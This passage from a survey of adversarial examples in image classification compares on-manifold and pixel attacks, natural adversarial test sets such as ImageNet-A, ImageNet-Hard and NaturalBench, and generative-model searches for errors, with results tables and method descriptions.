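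| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary | Latent code, most damaging size | 94.8% |
| Ordinary | Pixels, total length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| With random pixel noise | Pixels, total length 0.15 | 92.84% |

The pixel attack lowered accuracy by 86 points, and the latent attack by only 4. The two budgets are in different units, so they can't be made equal. But the difference isn't explained by the latent budget being too small, because Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes and one of the smaller ones lowered accuracy the most. Larger changes often altered the true label or made the curve easier to classify. A weakness in the gradient search may still explain part of the gap.

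The remaining on-manifold errors were mostly on hard cases, such as curves that nearly touch. The pixel attack worked on almost any image, including curves with large, obvious loops.

Training with noise also tests the explanation. The noise was about 32 times as long as the attack, so attacked images were no longer unusual compared with the training data, and most of the vulnerability disappeared. This defence may not carry over to photographs, since similar training had helped much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even on SineNet, doubling the image's width and height (and the length of the attack to match) lowered accuracy to 88.5%.

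### Evidence that on-manifold attacks are strong

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, reached a different conclusion on real datasets. They approximated the manifold with generative models and ran PGD on the latent code. The table gives the accuracy remaining under each attack.

| Dataset | Training | PGD on pixels | PGD on latent code |
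|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, pixels | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, pixels | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial, pixels | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, latent code | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, latent code | 3.21% | 26.66% |
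| ImageNet | Adversarial, latent code | 0.03% | 27.53% |

Xiao and colleagues say that on-manifold attacks succeed more often on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For ordinary networks, their results support this only on CIFAR-10, and by only two points. The latent attack also has an advantage because there is no limit on how much it can change the pixels.

Adversarial training against pixel attacks gives a classifier little protection against latent attacks, and training against latent attacks gives it none against pixel attacks. High robust accuracy under PGD is therefore no evidence that a classifier can handle realistic variations of an image.

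In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues gave both kinds of attack the same pixel budget. They worked out the directions in which CIFAR-10 images of the same class vary most and least. An ordinary network kept 12% accuracy when the attack could use only the 500 most variable directions, and 22% when it could use only the 500 least variable. For the same number of directions, the network was more sensitive to the kinds of change that real images show. PGD may still leave the manifold, because far more directions lead off it than along it. The stronger attack is also only loosely "on-manifold", since a flat space with 500 dimensions contains many images that look like nothing real.

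Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered about half a million images of three-dimensional objects with random camera and lighting settings, so they did not have to approximate the manifold. Their method, CMA-Search, starts from a correctly classified image and looks for a small change in these settings that causes an error. Without using gradients, it samples random settings near the current ones, keeps the most promising and samples again around them, always within the range used for training.

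| Network | Accuracy on random images | Images with a camera-change error nearby | Average change in camera position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% |

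These success rates are far higher than SineNet's, but the networks are also far less accurate. A classifier that gets a quarter of random images wrong will have errors close to many of the images it gets right. The success rate falls almost steadily as accuracy rises, as Stutz and colleagues' account predicts.

High accuracy isn't always enough, though. Madan and colleagues also trained networks on an artificial task in which every input value lies between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. The networks were more than 99% accurate, yet CMA-Search found an error within these ranges for nearly every test point until the training set became very large. Increasing the number of input values from 20 to 100 raised the number of training examples needed almost a hundredfold. With 500 values, ten million examples were not enough.

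For example, suppose a network takes 100 input values and wrongly puts its boundary where their average is 8. For the first class, the average of 100 random values is almost always within 2 of zero, so a random test will practically never reveal the mistake. But an input whose values are all 9 also belongs to that class, and the network misclassifies it.

An input can therefore lie inside the data distribution and still be extremely unlikely to occur. This weakens the claim that on-manifold errors are automatically more relevant to everyday use. An error that takes an extensive search to find may be as rare in practice as a PGD pattern, even if the image looks natural.

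### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much training data the networks had. SineNet's classifier was trained on 66 million images for a narrow task, more than a hundred times as many as Madan and colleagues used for their objects. With that much data, few on-manifold errors remain.

The studies also measure distance in different ways, neither of them wrong. Moving a camera by 2% can shift a black edge by one pixel against a white background, which changes some pixel values by the full range of 255. The new picture is then very close to the original in camera settings but far outside a budget of 8/255.

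A generative model only estimates the manifold, so it can produce images that don't belong to the real one. An attack on its latent code may then exploit the generator's flaws as well as the classifier's. Stutz and colleagues saw this in some of their generated letters. We can say firmly which images are on the manifold only for FONTS, SineNet and the rendered objects, all of which are much simpler than photographs.

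### The dimpled manifold model

In the plane example, the network's sensitivity to $x_3$ is an accident of its starting weights. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel argue in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that training actively uses such directions. In their account, the boundary between classes first moves close to the whole image manifold. Training then bends shallow dimples into the boundary so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other.

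If the score changes steeply away from the manifold, shallow dimples are enough to separate the classes. But every image then has an adversarial example a short distance above or below it. The model also explains why the attacker's pattern usually looks like noise. The attack moves the image off the manifold rather than towards pictures of the other class.

Shamir and colleagues could watch both phases in small networks with two or three inputs. For real images, they estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. They then measured how far PGD had to move an image when they restricted the attack either to directions along the manifold or to directions away from it.

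| Dataset | Unrestricted | Away from the manifold | Along the manifold | Along the manifold ÷ unrestricted | Ratio with no preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.300 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks that left the manifold had to go barely farther than unrestricted ones, while attacks along it had to go about four to six times as far. But the last column suggests a simpler explanation than dimples. If a linear classifier is equally sensitive in all $n$ directions and only $k$ of them lie along the manifold, an attack along the manifold has to go $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as far as an unrestricted one. For ImageNet, with 150,528 directions and an estimated 3,584 along the manifold, this ratio is 6.5.

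The measured ratio exceeds this value only on CIFAR-10. Standard attacks may therefore leave the manifold mainly because almost every direction leads away from it. The results don't show that training makes those directions especially steep. The manifold estimate is also rough. On ImageNet, the average distance between a photograph and its reconstruction was 38.8, about 260 times the distance the unrestricted attack needed.

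Xiao et al. and Madan et al. object more generally that leaving the manifold can't be the whole explanation, since errors also exist on it. Madan et al. prefer the theory that most high-dimensional data points lie close to a true class boundary, so even a slightly misplaced learned boundary causes errors nearby. The existence of on-manifold errors is a good objection to any claim that off-manifold directions explain all adversarial examples, but it doesn't rule out dimples as an explanation for those that PGD finds.

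*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explores a related idea. It considers the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with high confidence, and connects the dimension of this set to robust accuracy. In the plane example, the inputs that the classifier labels as cats fill a three-dimensional region, while real cats occupy only two dimensions.

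The dimpled manifold model leaves open why attacks often transfer between networks. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) offers a geometric explanation for the many cases where transfer fails. It argues that an attack drifts away from the data into regions where its success depends on quirks of the surrogate network, and it tries to improve transfer by suppressing the part of the change that leads off the manifold. If this is right, realistic adversarial examples should transfer better than those made with PGD.

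### Fragile but real features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a rival explanation, in which the attacker's pattern carries real information about the classes. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

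$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if it still does so after the attacker has made the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A faint texture that is common in photographs of dogs could be useful without being robust. People would not notice it, but training only for accuracy would encourage a network to use it, and an attacker could add it to a photograph of a cat.

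Ilyas and colleagues tested this by attacking CIFAR-10 training images until an ordinary network assigned each one to a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled each image with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It reached 63.3% accuracy when they had chosen the wrong classes at random, and 43.7% when every class had a fixed replacement. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

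The plane example can't reproduce this result. Suppose an attacker moves a cat at $x_1 = 1$ to $x_3 = -0.2$ and a dog at $x_1 = -1$ to $x_3 = 0.2$, then swaps their labels. A new linear classifier trained on these points from zero weights learns a negative weight on $x_1$ and a small positive one on $x_3$. On the original data, where $x_3$ is zero, it misclassifies both animals. The success of the real networks therefore suggests that the attacker's patterns contain something that also helps classify ordinary photographs.

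Shamir and colleagues reply that a curved boundary can produce the same result. The new network's boundary first moves close to the shifted images, then bends back to separate them according to their new labels. It ends up almost where the old network's boundary was, so it classifies the original images correctly. Shamir and colleagues consider the two accounts compatible and treat off-manifold directions as the fragile features.

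The fragile-features view explains transfer more clearly, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The architectures that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

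Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that all adversarial examples use such features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many do. They tested each adversarial example on four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. If the change also strongly affected the other networks' outputs, it had probably altered a feature of the data. Otherwise it had probably exploited a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

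With small budgets, a sizeable share of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were bugs. Above a certain budget, most used features. Bugs were also easy to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues made examples designed not to transfer, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured them. The network then classified 86% of them correctly. Ordinary PGD examples with a budget of 16/255 kept the attacker's chosen class 95% of the time. The bugs resemble the small pockets of error that may explain failed transfer, while the other examples reflect something that several networks have learned from the data. An attacked image that would never occur in practice can therefore still reveal a signal that the classifier uses to classify ordinary photographs.

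## Can natural adversarial examples be collected from real photographs?

A real photograph is a realistic input by definition, so collecting natural adversarial examples doesn't require estimating the data manifold. They are hard to find, though, because good classifiers get most photographs right, and many of their apparent errors come from wrong labels or pictures that show two objects. Hendrycks and colleagues dealt with both problems when they built ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 photographs.

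### Filtering the photographs

They worked in five steps:

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such that confusing any two would be a serious mistake. Mixing up a Norwich terrier and a Norfolk terrier reveals less about a classifier than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. They left out rare classes, classes that often form the backdrop of a picture, such as "valley", and classes that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb".
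2. They downloaded photographs of each class from sites including iNaturalist, where users upload and label pictures of wildlife, and Flickr. ImageNet's own test set was too small. After filtering, some classes would have had no images left.
3. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph. If either network got any crop right, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they deleted the photograph.
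4. They limited each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, to 15 photographs, so that a few common errors would not dominate the set.
5. Graduate students who had memorised the list of classes picked out clear photographs that showed only one of them.

For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. They kept the 8,925 that the networks misclassified, then reduced these to 1,452 by limiting repeated confusions. The students chose 80 of those. They could have chosen hundreds more, but the manual work on ImageNet-A and its companion set, ImageNet-O, already took several months. ImageNet-O tests whether a classifier can detect unfamiliar objects. It contains 2,000 images of things outside ImageNet's classes that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence.

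### The first results

DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that was not used in the filtering, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students also classified about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

The next table shows how much each change to a network helped. The first row is for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, with the same design as the filter networks but different weights. It still failed on nearly every photograph.

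| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 with squeeze-and-excitation | 6.2% |
| ResNet-50 with Res2Net blocks | 14.6% |
| ResNet-152 with Res2Net blocks | 22.4% |
| DeiT-small | 19.0% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

Going from 50 to 152 layers added about 4 points. So did squeeze-and-excitation, a simple form of self-attention that weights the network's features using a summary of the whole image. Res2Net blocks, which process features at several scales, added 12 points. The two DeiT networks are vision transformers, which rely on self-attention throughout. DeiT-small is about the same size as the smaller Res2Net network and scored 4 points higher, but its developers had also trained it on blended pairs of images, which gave a ResNet-50 a similar gain.

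More labelled data helped less than the best design changes. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images as ordinary ImageNet, reached 11.4% accuracy.

### An attacker who can choose any picture

These photographs also matter for security. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an attacker can choose real images to cause errors, and they call the usual perturbation budget restrictive. An attacker who can submit any picture can reproduce a known error without computing a gradient.

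Suppose an online marketplace uses a classifier to block listings for a banned item. A seller can photograph the item from odd angles and against odd backgrounds until one picture gets through, rather than having to disguise one particular photograph.

The dragonfly figures give a rough idea of how long this might take. About 11% of the downloaded photographs remained after the ResNet-50 filter, so someone drawing at random from that collection would need about nine tries on average to find one of them. A seller might need more, because pictures of a single object would resemble each other more closely and some of the remaining dragonfly photographs were probably mislabelled or unclear. But small changes between pictures can alter the prediction. In footage of a swimming alligator, the predicted class changed between frames, and the wrong answers included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

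The argument doesn't cover an attacker who has to get one specific image, such as a known illegal photograph, past the classifier. That attacker still has to alter the image, and a standard attack may be the best way to do so.

### Shortcuts

The photographs were chosen because they fool ResNet-50, but they also fool other networks. Hendrycks and colleagues point to shortcut learning as an explanation. For example, a network might recognise cows partly by the green pasture around them.

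A small calculation shows why accurate networks do this. Suppose that 90% of the cow photographs in a training set show grass, but only 5% of the camel photographs do. If cows and camels are equally common, and the background and the animal provide independent evidence, the background changes the log-odds of "cow" by

$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.05} \approx 2.89 \ \text{ with grass}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.10}{0.95} \approx -2.25 \ \text{ without it}$$

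Suppose the animal's shape adds 2 to the score. A cow on grass then scores 4.89, or 99% confidence in the right answer. The same cow on sand scores −0.25, so the classifier labels it a camel. Using the background is still the best policy on this training set, and it also raises accuracy on any test set where the animals and backgrounds are paired in the same way. Training on these photographs therefore favors using the background, even in different networks.

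The errors in ImageNet-A often fit this account. Networks associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) used Grad-CAM on 100 randomly chosen photographs from the dataset to highlight the parts of each image that contributed most to the network's prediction. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, the highlighted area did not overlap the object at all.

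Networks use other shortcuts besides backgrounds. Some rely heavily on colour and texture, and others overgeneralise from a simple shape, so they confuse tricycles with circles. One network confidently labelled a photograph "banana", but labelled it correctly after the researchers changed its colours.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to change what a ResNet-50 learned. They trained one to recognise places, which should give it different internal features, and then retrained it on ImageNet. It scored 1.6% on ImageNet-A, as one would expect if the shortcuts come from ImageNet's photographs. They fine-tuned another on 80% of ImageNet-A. Its accuracy on the rest stayed below 2%, which suggests that the errors are too varied for a network to correct with a few thousand examples.

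### Clutter, strange places and tiny objects

Li and colleagues accept that the photographs in ImageNet-A fool classifiers but question what they test. They found that these photographs have more distracting objects, more unusual settings (such as stingrays on the shore) and much smaller targets than ordinary ImageNet photographs. A classifier usually shrinks a photograph to a fixed size before processing it, so a small fox may cover too few pixels to be recognised.

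To measure the effect, ten volunteers cropped the photographs to the labelled object. They discarded 127 of the 7,500 photographs because these showed several classes of object or because they couldn't find the labelled object even when told what it was; one photograph labelled "ambulance" had no ambulance in it.

Li and colleagues then built ImageNet-A-Plus, a set of 3,286 photographs for testing how well classifiers recognise the object itself. They left out very small objects and cropped out some background so that the object filled about as much of the picture as in ImageNet. They also removed photographs that a ResNet-50 could classify correctly once cropped, so this set is filtered too. In the table, AdvProp is a training method that uses adversarial examples as extra training data.

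| Network | ImageNet-A | Cropped to the object | ImageNet-A-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% | 13.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 with squeeze-and-excitation | 14.2% | 38.0% | 19.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% | 36.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% | 49.6% |

Cropping removes the background and also enlarges the object. When Li and colleagues kept the object at roughly its original size, ResNet-50 reached 16.9% accuracy, so about two thirds of its gain came from removing the background. This figure needs some caution because the photographs were chosen from those ResNet-50 got wrong, so almost any change to them would let it get a few right. But ResNeXt-101, which wasn't used to choose the photographs, still gained 29 points from cropping.

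A system can also find the object without human help. Li and colleagues trained an object detector, which draws a box around each object and then names it. The detector, built on ResNeXt-101, classified 22.3% of ImageNet-A images correctly, compared with 7.4% for the same network used as a plain classifier at the same image size.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, found an even simpler remedy, which was to enlarge every photograph and keep only its centre. Objects in ImageNet-A tend to be near the middle of the photograph, so this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, and that of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, from 9.6% to 24.7%. Part of the progress on ImageNet-A could therefore come from networks learning to focus on the centre.

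Their most striking numbers are less informative. They made 324 zoomed versions of each photograph and counted a success if the classifier got any of them right. ResNet-50 reached 66.7% this way. But with only 200 classes, someone guessing at random 324 times would name the right one with a probability of

$$1 - \left(\frac{199}{200}\right)^{324} \approx 80\%$$

A test with 36 zooms is more convincing. ResNet-50 reached 55.7%, while random guessing would give about 17%. But the researchers picked those 36 because they worked well on the test images, and in practice no one specifies which zoom's prediction to use.

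Li and colleagues say that an ideal classifier should cope with unusual backgrounds and small objects. Their criticism is that many practical systems locate the object first, so the classifier inside them never has to. But when a plain classifier receives the whole photograph, an error caused by the background still counts as a failure. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) defends the photographs on these grounds, as evidence of a practical problem rather than a theoretical one. Photographs that show several classes or carry the wrong label are harder to defend, though the volunteers removed fewer than 2% for such reasons.

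Networks still do much worse than people when most of the background is removed. Two people whom Li and colleagues tested on 600 photographs from ImageNet-A-Plus scored 79.5% and 76.7%, compared with 49.6% for the best network. But both had scored at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so these pictures are harder for people too. Neither person recognised 47 of the 600. An image that people can't classify either is not really an adversarial example, although only two people were tested, and they may have missed some of the 47 because they didn't know the classes well enough.

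### The choice of filter

A filtered test set is hardest for the network used to filter it, which can reverse a ranking of networks. Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from images that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong at all 324 zooms. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and captions from the web, classifies an image by comparing it with the written names of the classes. After people checked the doubtful labels, 10,980 images remained. The set isn't purely natural, since it includes sketches, artistic renditions and photographs with added noise or fog.

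| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A (filtered with ResNet-50) | ImageNet-Hard (filtered with CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 1.8% | 7.3% |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 1.4% | 10.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 9.6% | 18.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 71.3% | 1.9% |

AlexNet, from 2012, is by far the least accurate of these networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but it beats ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and scores about four times as high as CLIP on ImageNet-Hard. These results don't mean that AlexNet is more robust, because a low score on a filtered set partly reflects how closely a network resembles the one used to filter it.

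The resemblance can be narrow. OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, which other researchers trained separately using CLIP's design, scored 15.6% on ImageNet-Hard. The best network in the 2023 tests, EfficientNet-L2, scored 39.0%. It also processes larger versions of the images, 800 pixels wide instead of 224, which may help with small objects.

Hendrycks and colleagues can defend their photographs by pointing to how well they transfer to other networks. The filter explains why ResNet-50 scores almost zero, but it doesn't by itself explain why DenseNet-121 gets only 2%, or why DeiT-base, a transformer, fails on more than 70%. They note that this transfer was not guaranteed, because in similarly filtered text datasets, the examples that one language model got wrong did not reliably fool even a weaker one. But the networks in their tests had mostly learned from ImageNet, and CLIP, which had not, got most of ImageNet-A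 right.

### From 2% to above 90%

Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose quickly once researchers trained on much larger collections of images.

| Network | Year | Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2017 | ImageNet | about 2% |
| DeiT-base | 2020 | ImageNet | 28.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 2020 | ImageNet | 44.7% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 2020 | ImageNet and a far larger collection | 83.7% |
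| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2021 | captioned images from the web | 71.3% |
| CoCa | 2022 | 4.8 billion | 90.2% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 2025 | 10 billion | 90.5% |
| PE-core, largest version | 2025 | 5.4 billion | 92.6% |

*Perception Encoder* (2025) introduces PE-core, a family of networks from Meta that, like CLIP, match images with text. Its largest version does better on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet, where it scores 85.4%. ImageNet-A has 200 classes that are easy to tell apart, while ordinary ImageNet has 1,000, many of them nearly alike, so the higher score doesn't show that the filtered photographs are easier. Still, its ImageNet-A score is slightly above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people.

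ImageNet-A is still in use, and newer networks do not always do better on it. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) compared five networks with 300 to 420 million parameters on ImageNet-A. Scores ranged from 79.9% to 90.2%, and a smaller version of PE-core from 2025 scored highest.

Model size seems to help a great deal on ImageNet-A. The three versions of PE-core have about 90 million, 320 million and 1.9 billion parameters in the part that processes images. They scored 62.4%, 89.0% and 92.6% on ImageNet-A, while their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet rose only from 78.4% to 85.4%. The larger versions also received higher-resolution images, so size doesn't explain the whole gain. Size is also not enough on its own, since EVA-18B, with 17.5 billion parameters, scored 87.3%, below the 320-million-parameter PE-core.

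Scores on ImageNet-A may also be inflated. Its photographs came from public websites, and Li and colleagues warn that training images gathered from the internet may come from similar sources. A network that has already seen a photograph with its caption has an unfair advantage.

Even with that caveat, the trend counts against part of the case for natural adversarial examples. In the experiments on DINOv2, a fourteenfold increase in size gave no practical protection against white-box PGD, while larger networks with more training data now classify most of ImageNet-A correctly. Natural examples would be the better test if large networks resisted standard attacks but still failed on natural examples.

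The comparison isn't quite fair, because PGD computes a new attack for every network, while ImageNet-A is a fixed set that researchers filtered with a 2015 design. A fairer comparison would repeat the filtering with each new classifier. ImageNet-Hard shows that this can work, since CLIP got 71.3% of the old photographs right but almost none of the new ones. But each repetition requires finding new candidates and having people check them, and as classifiers improve, there are fewer errors to find. An attacker may need only a few errors. At 92.6% accuracy, the largest PE-core still gets about 555 of the 7,500 photographs wrong, although some of those probably have bad labels.

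### Photographs with questions

*NaturalBench* (2024) extends the idea to vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. Here a natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph paired with a question that people answer easily but the model gets wrong.

The researchers searched collections of captioned photographs for pairs where CLIP and similar models matched one photograph with the other's caption. ChatGPT then read the two captions and wrote questions with a different answer for each photograph, such as "yes" for one and "no" for the other. Two people checked every question, and the researchers kept it only if both agreed on the correct answer. The English part of the benchmark has 7,600 combinations of a photograph, a question and an answer.

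Each NaturalBench test consists of two photographs and two questions, which makes four answers. This pairing stops a model from scoring well without using the photographs. In an older benchmark, a model could answer "Is there a black giraffe in the image?" by knowing that giraffes are usually brown. In NaturalBench, a model that gives the same answer to a question for both photographs is always wrong about one of them. GPT-3.5, a language model that received only the questions, did no better than chance even after training on half of the benchmark.

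Under the main score, group accuracy, a model passes a test only if all four answers are right. Random guessing passes one test in sixteen. The last column of the table shows each model's single-answer accuracy raised to the fourth power, which is what its group accuracy would be if its errors fell at random.

| | Single answers right | All four right | All four, if errors fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
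| People | 97.5% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 79.9% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 68.9% | 14.8% | 22.5% |

o3 trails people by 37 points on group accuracy but by only 11 points on single answers. The stricter group scoring makes the models look much worse, even though they get just as many single answers wrong.

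The weaker models do even worse than random errors would predict. Many of them favour one answer, such as "yes", so they tend to get one photograph in a pair right and the other wrong, and therefore fail nearly every group. Adjusting GPT-4o's threshold so that it had to give each answer twice within a group raised its group accuracy from 40.5% to 75.6%. This isn't practical in normal use, where a model is given one photograph without its partner, but it suggests that GPT-4o could often identify which photograph fitted an answer better, even when it gave the same answer for both. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two columns nearly agree, so this bias seems to matter less.

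The claim in *NaturalBench* that its method targets no specific model, unlike the one behind ImageNet-A, is only partly true. The photographs were selected as pairs that CLIP-style models confused, and many of the tested models, including LLaVA-1.5, use a version of CLIP to process images. This selection may therefore account for some of their failures. It is a less likely explanation for a model with a different image encoder, such as Qwen2-VL, which still failed most of the tests.

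As on ImageNet-A, larger models do better. Qwen2-VL's group accuracy rose from 23.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to 29.1% with 7 billion parameters and 36.9% with 72 billion. The highest scores in the table belong to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Several generations of stronger models have followed, so the gap between the best models and people is probably smaller now.

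## Can a search through a generative model find them?

Collecting natural adversarial examples only works if someone has already taken the right photographs, and sorting them for ImageNet-A took months. With a generative model, a tester can produce as many new images as they want and search them for ones that a classifier gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues developed an early version of this search in 2017, and their results already showed most of its later problems.

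### The nearest code that changes the answer

Zhao and colleagues used the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other (the name is unrelated to adversarial examples). The generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, a short list of random numbers (64 for MNIST digits), into an image, while the second network learns to tell these images from real ones. They then trained an inverter $I$ to estimate the latent code of a given image.

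To attack an image $x$, they look for the code closest to $I(x)$ whose image changes the answer of the classifier $f$:

$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

The attack measures distance between codes, so a small change can still alter many pixel values.

The simpler of their two search procedures works outwards from the original code:

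1. Compute the code $I(x)$ and set the radius $r$ to zero.
2. Make 5,000 random changes to the code, each with a length between $r$ and $r + 0.01$. Generate the images and classify them.
3. If no answer has changed, raise $r$ by 0.01 and repeat step 2. Otherwise, return the image whose code is closest to the original.

The faster procedure starts with a wide range of distances. If it finds images that change the answer, it makes the distance of the closest one the new upper limit and searches again below it. If it finds none, it raises the lower limit to the middle of the range. Once the range is narrow, it searches inwards in small steps until several steps in a row find nothing. The procedure gave similar results about four times as fast.

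Both procedures need only the classifier's outputs, so they work on random forests, which have no gradient, and on commercial services. In October 2017, Zhao and colleagues used the same method on Google Translate to find English sentences whose German translations omitted a verb. The translation of "People sitting in a living room eating", for example, left out the eating.

However, the attack takes many queries. To reach a distance of 1.61, the average for one of the digit classifiers, the simpler search would need 161 rounds of 5,000 images, or about 800,000 queries. Square, the black-box attack in AutoAttack, stops after 5,000 queries.

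### Better classifiers, less natural examples

Zhao and colleagues compared two digit classifiers on 100 test images. They also tested three text classifiers on 1,260 sentence pairs. The task, textual entailment, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack changed only the second sentence.

| Task | Classifier | Test accuracy | Average latent distance | How often its distance was the largest |
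|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random forest | 90.45% | 1.24 | 22% |
| Digits | LeNet | 98.71% | 1.61 | 78% |
| Entailment | Averaged word vectors | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% |
| Entailment | LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
| Entailment | TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |

Fooling more accurate classifiers required larger changes in both tasks. The researchers also trained networks with a single hidden layer of 2 to 1,024 neurons on the digits. Average distance and test accuracy both tended to rise with width. Across 80 networks with different sizes, regularisation and amounts of training data, distance and accuracy were strongly correlated.

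Larger changes also made the examples look less natural. In a small study with 20 digits and 13 responses per question, people judged 88% of the examples made against the random forest to look handwritten, but only 71% of those made against LeNet. They found the random forest's example closer to the original than LeNet's 87% of the time. Of the sentences made against the LSTM, people judged 86% to be grammatical and 81% to be similar to the original, compared with 78% and 58% for the more accurate TreeLSTM.

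So even in this early study, natural adversarial examples became harder to make, and less natural, as classifiers improved. Standard attacks are criticized for a similar problem, working less well on complex classifiers. The trend may not continue at larger sizes, because all the classifiers were tiny by current standards, and the widest single-layer network had only about 800,000 parameters. But the study doesn't support the idea that generated examples avoid the problem.

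Zhao and colleagues' examples did at least look more natural than standard ones. When people compared examples made against LeNet, they found Zhao and colleagues' changes more natural than FGSM's 78% of the time. In *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) asked ten people about examples made from 50 digits. The participants judged 97.8% of those from Zhao and colleagues' method to be sound, against 76.7% for PGD. Dia and colleagues' own method scored 100% on every question, so the test may have been too lenient to be informative.

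### Is latent distance a measure of robustness?

Zhao and colleagues proposed using the average latent distance to evaluate classifiers without labelled data. This is possible because the formula above compares the classifier's new answer with its old one and never uses the true class. But for the same reason, the search can't distinguish a mistake from a correct change of answer, such as when a 3 has turned into a real 8.

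Suppose the latent code is a single number, and the generator draws a 3 for codes below 2 and an 8 for codes above 2. The test set has one 3, with code 0, and one 8, with code 4. The next table shows the latent distance for three classifiers that switch from "3" to "8" at different codes.

| Classifier switches at | Distance for the 3 | Distance for the 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
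| 2 (correct) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

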